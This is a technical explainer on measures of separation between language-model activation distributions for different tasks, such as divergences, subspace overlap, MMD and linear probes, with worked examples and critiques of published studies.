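$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(A\,\|\,B) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\operatorname{tr}(C_B^{-1}C_A) - d + \ln\frac{\det C_B}{\det C_A} + \Delta^{\top}C_B^{-1}\Delta\right] .$$

The last term depends on the centroids and the other terms depend only on the covariances, so one can report how much of the divergence comes from each part. The divergence is 1.125 for $A$ and $B_3$.

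The divergence depends on the direction of the comparison. For two one-dimensional clouds with the same centre and variances of 100 and 1, it is 47.2 from wide to narrow and 1.8 from narrow to wide. This is because most of the wide cloud's points are nearly impossible under the narrow Gaussian, while the narrow cloud's points are only somewhat unlikely under the wide one. Researchers often average the two directions to get a single number.

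Neither measure gives a finite answer when a covariance matrix has no inverse. This happens when there are fewer points than dimensions, because the determinants are then zero. To avoid this, one can reduce the number of dimensions first or add a small constant to every variance, but the result then depends on that choice.

The benefit is that both are unchanged by any invertible linear change of coordinates. If a layer stretched the vertical axis tenfold in both $A$ and $B_3$, $\tilde F$ would rise from 1.03 to 1.20 and the squared Bures distance from 2 to 101, while $D_B$ would stay at 0.223. Such a stretch need not change the network's behaviour.

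| Measure | $A$ and $B_1$ | $A$ and $B_2$ | $A$ and $B_3$ | Needs invertible covariance | Unchanged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tilde F$ | 0 | 0 | 1.03 | no | rotation, change of unit |
| Squared Bures distance | 0 | 0 | 2 | no | rotation |
| Squared Fréchet distance | 4 | 4 | 2 | no | rotation |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.223 | yes | any invertible linear map |
| KL divergence, from $A$ | 0.5 | 2 | 1.125 | yes | any invertible linear map |

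Anisotropy makes the choice between these measures important. Suppose a layer has one rogue dimension with a standard deviation of 100 for both tasks, and 999 others with a standard deviation of 1 for one task and 2 for the other. The ideal guesser would almost never be wrong, and $D_B$ is about 111. But $\tilde F$ is only 0.009, because it is built from squared variances, so the one dimension where the tasks have the same variance outweighs the 999 where they differ. The Bures distance uses standard deviations and is less affected, though its square is still only 4% of the maximum possible for clouds of that size.

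### Computer science, Shakespeare and hate speech

In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) used $\tilde F$ to ask whether two classes of text with nearly the same centroid still differ in covariance. They chose three pairs of classes that people should find progressively harder to separate: computer science versus Shakespeare, information security versus the theory of computation, and hateful versus non-hateful tweets from the 2020 US presidential election.

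They ran 100 sentences per class through two models. GPT-OSS-20B is an open-weight model from OpenAI with 2,880-dimensional activations. BERT-large-uncased is much smaller, with 1,024 dimensions, and processes the whole sentence at once instead of left to right. For each sentence, they averaged the final layer's activations over the tokens. They then reduced the data to 50 principal components (the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most) and computed $\tilde F$. To get a null distribution, they shuffled the class labels 1,000 times and recomputed $\tilde F$ each time. The $p$-value is the share of shuffles for which $\tilde F$ was at least as large as with the original labels.

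They also report a cosine ratio, a between-to-within ratio like $R$ that uses cosine distances, so 1 again means no separation.

| Pair | Model | Cosine ratio | $\tilde F$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, Shakespeare | GPT-OSS-20B | 1.406 | 1.238 | below 0.001 |
| | BERT-large | 1.487 | 1.267 | below 0.001 |
| Information security, theory of computation | GPT-OSS-20B | 1.358 | 1.268 | below 0.001 |
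| | BERT-large | 1.505 | 1.195 | below 0.001 |
| Hateful, non-hateful tweets | GPT-OSS-20B | 1.012 | 0.416 | 0.025 |
| | BERT-large | 1.012 | 0.492 | 0.130 |

Ponde and colleagues conclude that separability broadly tracks how distinct the concepts are to people, and that neither the position nor the shape of the clouds is a reliable signal for hate speech. The gap between the tweets and the other pairs is large, but the two academic pairs don't consistently follow the expected order. In BERT, $\tilde F$ is higher for computer science and Shakespeare than for the two branches of computer science, as expected, but in GPT-OSS-20B it is lower. The cosine ratio follows the expected order in GPT-OSS-20B but not in BERT.

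The scale may be part of the trouble, since values of 1.2 to 1.27 are not far below the limit of 1.41 for matrices of equal norm and leave little room to rank the pairs. The values could also reflect a difference in how varied each task's activations are. If the activations for Shakespeare quotations were more spread out than those for algorithm definitions, $\tilde F$ would rise even if both sets varied along the same directions.

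The source of the text is a bigger worry. The computer science class consists of sentences such as a definition of time complexity, and the Shakespeare class of lines such as "Brevity is the soul of wit." They differ in period, grammar and purpose as well as in topic. The information security and theory of computation sentences come from Wikipedia and other public sources, and the mix of sources may differ between the two classes. The tweets all come from one collection, which Ponde and colleagues chose so that platform and style would not separate the classes. So the fall in $\tilde F$ from about 1.2 to below 0.5 coincides with a change from loosely to closely matched text. Comparing computer science with modern encyclopedia sentences about Shakespeare's plays would help show how much of the difference comes from the concepts.

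BERT's $\tilde F$ for the tweets is higher than GPT-OSS-20B's (0.492 against 0.416) but less significant, so random groupings must produce larger values in BERT. An $\tilde F$ of 0.4 or 0.5 from samples this small is therefore hard to interpret without the shuffles. The shuffled values also depend on more than covariance within the classes. Each shuffled group mixes members of both classes, so if the class centroids differ, the distance between them adds to each group's covariance. This shared component can lower $\tilde F$ in the shuffled data and make the real value look more unusual than it is. Subtracting each class's centroid before shuffling would avoid this, though it probably wouldn't change the conclusion for values around 1.2.

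Ponde and colleagues also split the Gaussian KL divergence into a part due to the means and a part due to the covariances. From the first academic pair to the second, the covariance share rose from 43% to 44% in GPT-OSS-20B and from 40% to 47% in BERT. For the tweets it was 93% to 94%. They take this as a sign that the shape of the distribution accounts for more of the difference between classes as the centroids get closer. The one-point rise in GPT-OSS-20B is very little support for that, and the high share for the tweets is close to what noise alone would produce. If both classes came from the same Gaussian, two samples of 100 points in 50 dimensions would put about 96% of the expected divergence in the covariance term, because there are only 50 averages to estimate but 1,275 variances and covariances.

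They also tried putting an instruction to classify the text before each sentence, leaving the instruction's tokens out of the average. In GPT-OSS-20B, $\tilde F$ fell from 1.238 to 1.157 for computer science and Shakespeare, and from 0.416 to 0.389 for the tweets, where $p$ rose to 0.058. In BERT, $\tilde F$ for the tweets fell from 0.492 to 0.483, with $p$ at 0.165. They suggest that an identical prompt moves all the activations towards a common region. That would explain the fall, but they tried only one prompt per pair, and only the final layer. They acknowledge that classification may still be possible when these measures show a lack of separation.

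### Subspace overlap

Much of the difficulty with $\tilde F$ comes from mixing the size of the variation with its direction. Subspace overlap compares directions alone.

The calculation starts by finding the $k$ leading principal components of each task's point cloud, after subtracting that task's centroid. These are $k$ perpendicular directions, and together they span a $k$-dimensional subspace. Let $U_A$ and $U_B$ be the $d \times k$ matrices with the two sets of directions as columns. The singular values of $U_A^{\top}U_B$ are the cosines of the *principal angles* between the subspaces. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, describe what these angles are: the first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, the second is the smallest that remains among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. The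 overlap is the average of the squared cosines,

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i = \frac{1}{k}\left\|U_A^{\top}U_B\right\|_F^2 .$$

The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if they coincide. When the subspaces have different dimensions, one divides by the smaller dimension, and an overlap of 1 means that the smaller subspace lies inside the larger.

With $k=1$, the overlap of $A$ with $B_1$ or $B_2$ is 1, because all three clouds are widest horizontally. The overlap of $A$ with $B_3$ is 0.

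Subspaces can also be chosen for their causal effect on the model's answer instead of by principal components. Feucht and colleagues studied how Llama-3.1-8B adds numbers and answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. For each task, they searched for a subspace whose contents, when copied from one prompt's activations into another's, changed the answer in the predicted way. The subspaces that held the answers for months, weekdays, hours and plain addition overlapped more around layers 16 to 20, well above the level for random subspaces. Copying also worked between tasks. When they copied from the August question into an unrelated addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, the sum of 6 and 8. Overlap went with shared computation in these subspaces, but they were selected for their effect on the answer, which the directions of greatest variance may not have.

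### What overlap to expect by chance

The null value for random subspaces follows from symmetry. Take a random direction in $d$ dimensions and write it as a vector of length 1. Its $d$ squared entries add up to 1, and none is special, so each averages $1/d$. The same holds along any set of perpendicular axes, including ones that line up with $U_A$. On average, then, a fraction $k/d$ of the vector's squared length lies inside the first subspace. Each of the $k$ columns of $U_B$ contributes $k/d$ in this way, so the expected total is $k^2/d$, and dividing by $k$ gives

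$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overlap}] = \frac{k}{d} .$$

For $k=4$ and $d=5{,}120$, the null value is 0.00078. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses these dimensions and confirms the null value by simulation. If the subspaces have different dimensions, the null value is the larger dimension divided by $d$.

Other ways of summarizing the same angles give different values for random subspaces. Feucht and colleagues average the cosines without squaring them, as does *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026). For random 16-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, the average squared cosine is 0.004, but the average cosine is about 0.05. Some papers report the angles themselves. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), random low-rank subspaces in about 4,000 dimensions had an average angle of 88.7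 degrees. The smallest angle tends to be lower for larger subspaces, so *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) draws 1,000 random pairs of subspaces with matching dimensions for each comparison.

Activation spaces have so many dimensions that nearly any two small sets of directions are close to perpendicular, so nearly perpendicular subspaces for two tasks are not evidence that the model has learned to represent the tasks separately.

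The random-subspace null, by contrast, is far too easy to beat. It is calculated as if activations could vary equally well along any direction, but anisotropic activations vary mostly along a few directions whatever the input. If a model's activations were spread evenly over 50 of its 5,120 dimensions, two unrelated four-dimensional subspaces would have an expected overlap of $4/50 = 0.08$, about a hundred times the nominal null value of $4/5{,}120 \approx 0.0008$.

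*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests whether a contrast in persona affects activations along the same directions in medicine, code, finance and sports. The average overlap between these domains was 0.513, about 657 times the null value. Contrasts in writing style had an overlap of 0.801, and contrasts in topic 0.455. In a test that shuffled labels between types of contrast, persona overlapped significantly more than topic ($p = 0.0017$) but not more than style ($p = 0.9885$). These comparisons with other types of contrast are much more informative than the factor of 657.

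*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* also compares subspaces from independently trained models. These subspaces have realistic variance, but there is no reason to expect their directions to line up.

An overlap well above every null value can come from something the tasks' data have in common, such as the wording of the prompts. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) compared five categories of request that a chat model might refuse, such as requests for pirated material or phishing messages. They found high overlap between the categories and attributed most of it to directions that track the decision to refuse or comply. After they removed the two directions most closely tied to that decision, the average overlap was 0.667 in Llama-3-8B, 0.332 in Mistral-7B and 0.266 in Gemma-2-9B, still hundreds of times the value for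 random subspaces. But the data for every category used the same pair of instructions, one telling the model to comply and one to refuse, so some of the remaining overlap may come from how the model responds to that wording.

### Choosing the number of directions

The overlap of $A$ and $B_3$ is 0 for $k=1$ and 1 for $k=2$, since two directions span the plane. Real data have more dimensions, but the overlap still depends on $k$. A small $k$ may leave out directions that matter, while a large $k$ includes directions with little variance, where the estimates are mostly noise. If the $k$th and $(k+1)$th components have similar variances, a slightly different sample could swap them.

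A common rule is to keep enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance, such as 95%. Sharma and colleagues instead chose $k$ by intervention. In Gemma-2-9B, they deleted one, two or three directions for each category of request and measured how much the model's preference between refusing and complying changed. The average effect was 2.1, 4.3 and 4.2 on the category itself, and 1.2, 3.8 and 5.1 on the other categories. They chose two because a third direction increased the effect on other categories without increasing the effect on the category itself. This justifies the choice better than a fixed variance threshold does, though the result applies to one layer of one model. Without such a test, plotting the overlap against $k$ at least shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice.

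Overlap also doesn't account for how much variance lies in each direction. Suppose two tasks both vary mainly along the same two axes, one with variances of 100 and 1 and the other with 1 and 100. For $k=2$ their overlap is 1, although the two clouds are stretched along different axes and $\tilde F$ is 1.40, almost at its limit.

A companion measure restores some of this information. *Keep It CALM* (2026), on removing unsafe concepts from image generators, calculates the "captured energy" of a text embedding, meaning the share of its squared length that lies inside a subspace. For two tasks, the equivalent is the share of task $B$'s variance that falls inside task $A$'s subspace,

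$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}\left(U_A^{\top} C_B\, U_A\right)}{\operatorname{tr} C_B} .$$

The leading direction of $A$ accounts for 80% of the variance in $A$ and 20% of the variance in $B_3$. This measure can differ depending on which task supplies the subspace, so the values for both tasks' subspaces are worth reporting.

### A case where the subspaces were known

Nobody knows which subspaces a language model should use for addition and translation, so we can't check a measured overlap between them against a correct value. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) constructed a setting where theory predicts the subspaces.

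The training data came from five small random processes, or factors, running in parallel. At every step, three of the factors each emitted one of three symbols, and the other two each emitted one of four. Each of the $3^3 \times 4^2 = 432$ combinations had its own token. A small transformer learned to predict the next token, with no indication that each token represented five separate symbols.

To predict well, the transformer has to keep an estimate of each factor's hidden state, and each estimate varies in two dimensions. It can store the five estimates separately, in perpendicular planes, which takes $5 \times 2 = 10$ dimensions, or represent every combination of states jointly, which takes $3^5 - 1 = 242$. When the factors are independent, storing the estimates separately loses no information.

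The trained transformer used the compact version. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in its activations, whereas the joint version would have needed 135. The main model had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint version, but a model with 480 gave similar results. When Shai and colleagues added noise that makes the compact version lose information, the transformers still compressed to about ten dimensions early in training and expanded only later.

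To find each factor's subspace, they generated sequences that varied that factor and held the other four fixed. They subtracted the average activation for each setting of those four and took the principal components of what remained. The five resulting point clouds had the same centroid, so only their directions of variation could separate them. They calculated the overlap between subspaces for all ten pairs of factors.

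Before training, the overlaps were substantial for every $k$. After training, they fell markedly for all ten pairs, but only in the first two principal components, which is the number the theory assigns to each factor. Someone who had chosen a much larger $k$ could have missed the separation. Random planes in 120 dimensions have an expected overlap of $2/120$, or 0.017, but random weights produced far more overlap than that because every input passes through the same weights. Shai and colleagues therefore used a set of randomly initialized models as their baseline.

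They also checked the result by counting the dimensions required to capture 95% of the variance. The total was 14 when they treated the five factors separately and 12 when they combined all the data. They interpret the similar counts as a sign that the subspaces are approximately perpendicular. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, and weaker than the pairwise overlaps, because the dimensions can add up even when the subspaces aren't perpendicular. For example, two lines at 45 degrees have an overlap of 0.5, but if the data along each have equal variance, capturing 95% of the combined variance still takes two dimensions, the same as for perpendicular lines.

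Measuring subspace overlap therefore revealed a separation that theory had predicted, in a small network with artificial data. All five factors are active in every input, so they are not quite tasks. The method also required varying one factor while holding the others fixed. Two datasets of ordinary prompts, by contrast, differ in vocabulary, length and format at once, so the leading principal components of their activations may reflect any of these differences.

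## Distribution distances and classifiers

Means and covariance matrices leave out the shape of a point cloud. Suppose that along one direction, a model's activations for addition form a single Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, while those for translation form two equal clusters centred at −0.9 and 0.9, each with variance 0.19. Both tasks then have mean 0 and variance 1, so the measures described so far can't distinguish them. But an ideal classifier would be right 63.2% of the time, mainly by guessing translation near either cluster's centre.

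Measures that use the individual points can detect such differences. Some compare the points directly, and others train a classifier to tell the tasks apart.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how similar points are within each task with how similar they are across tasks. It needs a *kernel*, a function that scores the similarity of two points. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

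$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 for identical points and approaches 0 for distant ones. The *bandwidth* $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance. If $x$ and $x'$ are independent points from task $A$, and $y$ and $y'$ are independent points from task $B$, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y) .$$

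When the tasks have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the MMD is 0. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) explains that some kernels also give 0 for certain pairs of different distributions, but "characteristic" kernels never do. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, so with enough data its MMD can detect any difference between the distributions.

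MMD is also a distance between the two tasks' centroids, but the kernel first implicitly converts each activation vector into a much longer list of features.

To estimate MMD from $n$ points of one task and $m$ of the other, one averages over pairs. *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the unbiased estimator:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne i'} k(x_i,x_{i'}) + \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{j \ne j'} k(y_j,y_{j'}) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j) .$$

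The first two sums leave out each point's similarity to itself, which is always 1. Including it would make two samples from the same task look different. For two samples of 100 points from $A$ and a bandwidth of 2.5, the expected value would be 0.0085 instead of 0. That bias is about a fifth of the true value for $A$ and $B_3$. The unbiased estimate can be slightly negative when the tasks are very similar.

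The bandwidth determines which differences count. For the four example clouds, the exact values of $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ are:

| Bandwidth $\sigma$ | $A$ and $B_1$ | $A$ and $B_2$ | $A$ and $B_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.0031 | 0.0010 |
| 1 | 0.077 | 0.187 | 0.052 |
| 2.5 | 0.151 | 0.248 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.037 | 0.0008 |

With a very wide bandwidth, $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ approaches $\|\Delta\|^2/\sigma^2$, so $\mathrm{MMD}$ becomes a rescaled Euclidean distance between centroids. $B_1$ and $B_2$ then look almost the same, and $B_3$ nearly vanishes. With a very narrow bandwidth, only pairs of almost identical points contribute. A layer with thousands of dimensions may have no such pairs, and then every term of the estimate is close to 0.

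A common compromise is the median heuristic, which sets $\sigma$ to the median of all pairwise distances in the sample (*Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling*, 2026), roughly 2.5 for these clouds. *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020) cites a finding that any bandwidth above the median gives the same power (the chance of detecting a real difference), but this can't be true of every kind of difference. With 100 inputs per task and $\sigma = 10$, sampling error in the MMD for $A$ and $B_3$ has a standard deviation of about 0.001, which is more than the true value, whereas with $\sigma = 1$ the true value is several times the sampling error.

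The choice of $\sigma$ also affects comparisons between checkpoints. If $\sigma$ stays fixed, the MMD changes whenever the activations grow or shrink. Recomputing the median at each checkpoint removes this dependence on scale, but high-variance rogue dimensions can still dominate the distances inside the kernel, as they dominate Euclidean distance. Kernel tests can also lose power as the number of dimensions grows (*On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, 2014).

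### Sliced Wasserstein distance

For clouds that aren't Gaussian, the Wasserstein distance is slow to compute in many dimensions, but in one dimension it only requires sorting. The optimal way to move one cloud onto the other pairs the smallest value of one task with the smallest of the other, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on. If one task has the values 3, −1 and 0 and the other has 2, 5 and 0, sorting gives (−1, 0, 3) and (0, 2, 5). The gaps are 1, 2 and 2, and their mean square is 3.

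The sliced Wasserstein distance repeats this calculation along many random directions. For each direction, it projects both clouds onto the line, sorts the two lists of numbers, pairs them by rank and averages the squared gaps. It then averages over $L$ directions:

$$\mathrm{SW}^2 = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a^{(\ell)}_{(i)} - b^{(\ell)}_{(i)}\right)^2 ,$$

where $a^{(\ell)}_{(i)}$ is the $i$th smallest projection of task $A$ on direction $\ell$, and $b^{(\ell)}_{(i)}$ is the same for task $B$. There is no bandwidth to choose and no matrix to invert. The formula assumes equal sample sizes, though matching quantiles instead of individual points extends it to unequal ones.

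The squared distance from $A$ is 2 for both $B_1$ and $B_2$, and 0.49 for $B_3$. If two clouds differ only in position, the distance is the Euclidean distance between their centroids divided by $\sqrt{d}$, so a shift of a given size produces the same distance along a wide axis as along a narrow one. Its advantage over Euclidean distance is that it also reflects differences in spread and shape.

The random directions also add error. In a high-dimensional layer, most of them are nearly perpendicular to any given difference between the tasks. If the tasks differ only by a shift, using 100 directions leaves an error of about 14% in the squared distance, even with unlimited data. Using the same directions at every checkpoint keeps this error from being mistaken for a change in the model, at least if the direction of the shift stays the same.

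### Classifiers as measures

MMD and sliced Wasserstein distance have units that are hard to interpret. A classifier gives a more familiar number, the percentage of inputs whose task it identifies correctly. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) turns this idea into a statistical test. The test labels every point with its source, shuffles the points and splits them into a training set and a test set. It then trains a classifier on the training set and computes a $p$-value from the classifier's accuracy on the test set.

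If the two distributions are identical, no classifier can do better than guessing. With equal numbers of points from each source and $n$ test points, accuracy then has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of $1/(4n)$. For 100 test points the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 58.2% is significant at the 5% level. If the classifier's true accuracy is $\frac{1}{2}+\varepsilon$, the chance of detecting the difference at significance level $\alpha$ is approximately

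$$\Phi\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n} - \frac{1}{2}\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{4}-\varepsilon^2}}\right).$$

Lopez-Paz and Oquab used small neural networks and nearest-neighbour classifiers. In one test, they compared five pairs of subject categories, using papers from the NIPS machine-learning conference. The neural network detected the difference essentially every time for all five pairs, while the standard MMD test detected it in 88% to 100% of trials, depending on the pair.

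*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that in tests based on classifier accuracy, the training points can't contribute to the final statistic, and that counting right and wrong answers reduces power because it discards the classifier's confidence. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) shows that, for Gaussians with a known covariance, the accuracy of Fisher's linear classifier detects differences in means at the best possible rate, up to a constant factor. That factor may matter when there are few samples, many dimensions and a weak signal, as in many activation datasets.

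A statistically significant result can come from a small separation. With 10,000 test inputs, an accuracy of 51% would be significant even though the tasks' representations overlap almost completely.

In work on language models, the usual classifier is a *linear probe*. It computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ for each activation vector $x$ and predicts one task if the score is positive and the other if it is negative, so the boundary between the tasks is a hyperplane. Training, usually by logistic regression, sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. Some papers call the probe's accuracy task decodability. Only accuracy on new inputs reliably measures separability, because a probe can overfit its training inputs. Unlike Euclidean distance, a probe can give little weight to a noisy dimension.

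Nearest-neighbour methods measure separability without fitting a boundary. *Estimating class separability of text embeddings with persistent homology* (Gourgoulias, Ghalyan and colleagues, 2023) uses the Thornton index, the share of a point's nearest neighbours (here, ten) that have the same label as the point. With two equally large tasks and plenty of data, the index is 50% if the two clouds of points coincide and 100% if they don't overlap. It works for clouds of any shape, but a rogue dimension can determine which points count as neighbours.

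### When no straight boundary works

$A$ and $B_3$ show how much the type of classifier matters. The two clouds have the same centre, so their projections onto any line are bell curves that also share a centre. One curve may be wider, but a random point from $A$ still has exactly a 50% chance of landing to the right of a random point from $B_3$. This probability is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), so every linear projection has an AUC of 0.5.

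A linear classifier can do slightly better than chance. The best straight boundary is a vertical line about 1.36 units to one side of the centre, and 24.8% of the points in $A$ and 8.7% of those in $B_3$ lie beyond it. A classifier that labels points beyond the line as $A$ and all others as $B_3$ is correct for 24.8% of $A$ and 91.3% of $B_3$, an average of 58.1%.

A quadratic classifier can also use squares and products of the coordinates. The best one compares $x^2$ with $y^2$, which is the ideal guesser's rule, so it reaches the full 70.5%. Its boundary is a pair of crossed diagonals. Using $x^2 - y^2$ as a score gives an AUC of 0.8.

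| Measure | $A$ and $B_1$ | $A$ and $B_2$ | $A$ and $B_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, best straight boundary | 69.1% | 84.1% | 58.1% |
| AUC, best linear projection | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Nearest neighbours from the same task | 60.2% | 77.4% | 64.1% |
| Accuracy, best quadratic boundary | 69.1% | 84.1% | 70.5% |
| AUC, best quadratic score | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

With 100 test points, the classifier test would detect the difference between $A$ and $B_3$ about half the time with the best straight boundary and 99.6% of the time with the best quadratic one.

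A network may therefore still distinguish two tasks whose representations are not linearly separable. A low linear score rules out only a flat boundary, and the network's later layers are not restricted to one. For example, an MLP block could approximate $x^2 - y^2$ and turn a difference in spread into a difference in position. But if a flexible classifier finds the difference, that doesn't show that the network uses it.

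### Accuracy, AUC and margin

Accuracy depends on the classifier's cut-off. Adding the same large number to every score would make the classifier predict the same task for every input, and its accuracy would fall to 50% on a balanced test set. The AUC would stay the same because it depends only on the order of the scores. Comparing accuracy with AUC can therefore show whether a probe has a useful direction but the wrong cut-off.

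If a flat boundary separates the training points perfectly, many others usually do too. A hard-margin support vector machine picks the one furthest from the nearest points, and that distance is the margin. The margin can keep growing after every point is on the correct side, but it has the same arbitrary unit as Euclidean distance, so it needs dividing by some measure of spread. It also depends entirely on the few points closest to the boundary, and adding more inputs can shrink it but never increase it.

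Accuracy and AUC have a maximum, and classifiers often reach it when separating different tasks. Suppose two Gaussian clouds with the same covariance are a Mahalanobis distance of 6 apart. The best possible classifier is 99.87% accurate, and a test on 200 inputs will most likely give 100%. If training doubled the distance to 12, the test would still give 100%, and a fall back to 6 would most likely leave the result unchanged. So a flat accuracy curve at the maximum is no evidence that separation has stopped changing. Margin and Mahalanobis distance can still show the change.

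However, a measure that keeps rising after accuracy levels off isn't necessarily better. Gourgoulias and colleagues fine-tuned three small text models for classification and recorded several measures after each pass through the data. Accuracy and the Thornton index levelled off, while the Calinski-Harabasz index, a ratio of variance between clusters to variance within them, kept rising. But they computed this index on ten clusters that an algorithm found without using the labels, so its rise shows that the activations were gathering into tighter clusters, which need not match the classes. Accuracy also hadn't necessarily reached a ceiling, since in one example it ended at 0.88.

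### Testing a probe on another task

A model can represent a concept the same way in two tasks even when its representations of those tasks are easy to tell apart. *Probe transfer* tests for this by training a probe for the concept on one task and applying it to the other without retraining.

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) did this for true and false sentences in English and German. They recorded the activations of Llama 3-8B at the last token of short statements, such as one that places a city in a particular country. They trained truth probes on equal numbers of affirmative and negated English statements, then tested them on 600 statements translated into German. Their own method was only a few percentage points less accurate in German than in English. A single direction therefore separates true from false in both languages, even though their words are mostly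 different and a probe for language would presumably score close to 100%.

Their model of the activations explains how this is possible. They approximate the activation vector of a statement as

$$x \approx \mu_{\text{topic}} + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P ,$$

where $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector $\mu_{\text{topic}}$ is the average for a group of statements, such as English statements about cities. Different groups may have averages that are far apart, but this has no effect on the general truth direction $t_G$.

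The other direction, $t_P$, explains an earlier failure in which probes trained only on affirmative statements did badly on negated ones. For affirmative statements, the difference between true and false is $2(t_G + t_P)$. For negated ones, it is $2(t_G - t_P)$. A probe that uses the affirmative difference as its direction therefore separates negated statements by an amount proportional to

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2 ,$$

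which is zero if the two vectors have the same length. Truth remains linearly readable in both kinds of statement, but along different directions. Training on both kinds recovers $t_G$.

A probe's cut-off may not transfer even when its direction does. On the 1,496 statements about cities, Bürger and colleagues found an AUC of 1.0 along $t_G$, but the probe made about 200 errors, all false statements classified as true. In their model, a group's average can have a component along $t_G$, which shifts all of that group's scores. Accuracy alone therefore understates how well the direction transferred.

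Similar wording in the two tasks could also produce transfer. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares probe scores with a "floor", the score attainable from simple features of the input text. It applies this comparison to four influential probing studies, including one on truth, and finds that some of their claims hold up, while the input text largely explains the results behind others. Transfer is therefore better evidence of a shared representation when the probe clearly beats such a floor.

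Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct, on seven datasets that included trivia, biology and arithmetic. Probes transferred among three datasets of factual questions but mostly failed elsewhere. Training on all the other datasets together didn't fix this. A misplaced cut-off can't be the cause, because the scores were AUCs, which don't depend on a cut-off. In a two-dimensional plot of the activations, most tasks formed distinct clusters, and the difference between right and wrong answers was small by comparison.

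These results don't necessarily contradict those of Bürger and colleagues, because recognizing that a sentence is false may be quite different from recognizing an error in one's own arithmetic. But "orthogonal" is too strong. Azizian and colleagues call probe directions nearly orthogonal when their cosine similarity is below 0.5. Random directions in the model's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.017 in absolute value, so 0.3 would be a considerable overlap. They also treat the different directions as the cause of the failed transfer, though their evidence is a correlation of 0.59 between similarity and performance.

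Two tasks can share a truth direction and still produce probes that point in different directions. As with Mahalanobis distance, the best boundary depends on the noise as well as on the difference between averages, so if the tasks have different covariances, their probes will tilt away from the shared direction differently. Failed transfer is therefore weaker evidence that representations differ than successful transfer is that they are shared. Failed transfer is also uninformative if the concept can't be decoded from the second task. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), which studies whether grammaticality probes generalize between languages, first checks that a probe does better than chance within each language.

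Neuroscientists use the same design on recordings of neurons and call it cross-condition generalization. They train a decoder to read a variable, such as whether an animal expects a reward, under some experimental conditions and test it under others. Ordinary decoding accuracy can't replace this test. For example, if the four centroids of true and false sentences in English and German form a parallelogram, the step from false to true is the same in both languages and a probe transfers. If the centroids are instead equally far from one another, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron, any two can still be separated from the other two, but the English step is perpendicular to the German one. A probe along the English step then gives both German centroids the same score.

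### How many tasks fit in one layer

With many tasks, one can also ask whether a flat boundary could separate any group of them from the rest. *Manifold capacity* measures this.

If $P$ points are scattered at random in $N$ dimensions and each is randomly given one of two labels, a flat boundary through the origin can separate the labels exactly half the time when $P = 2N$. The transition around this value is abrupt when $N$ is large. In 1,000 dimensions, 1,800 points are almost always separable, but 2,200 points are separable only about once in 100,000 attempts. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) gives this limit of two points per dimension as the capacity of a linear readout.

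In 2018, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky extended the theory from points to point clouds, which they call *manifolds*. Each cloud gets a single label, and the boundary must put the entire cloud on the correct side. The capacity $\alpha$ is the largest number of clouds per dimension for which such a boundary usually exists.

A counting argument shows why the dimension of the clouds matters. Suppose each cloud extends without limit along $D$ directions of its own. The boundary must run parallel to all of them, or it would cut through a cloud. With $P$ clouds this uses up $PD$ dimensions and leaves $N - PD$ in which to separate the $P$ centres. The limit of two points per dimension then gives $P = 2(N - PD)$, or

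$$\alpha = \frac{P}{N} = \frac{2}{1+2D} .$$

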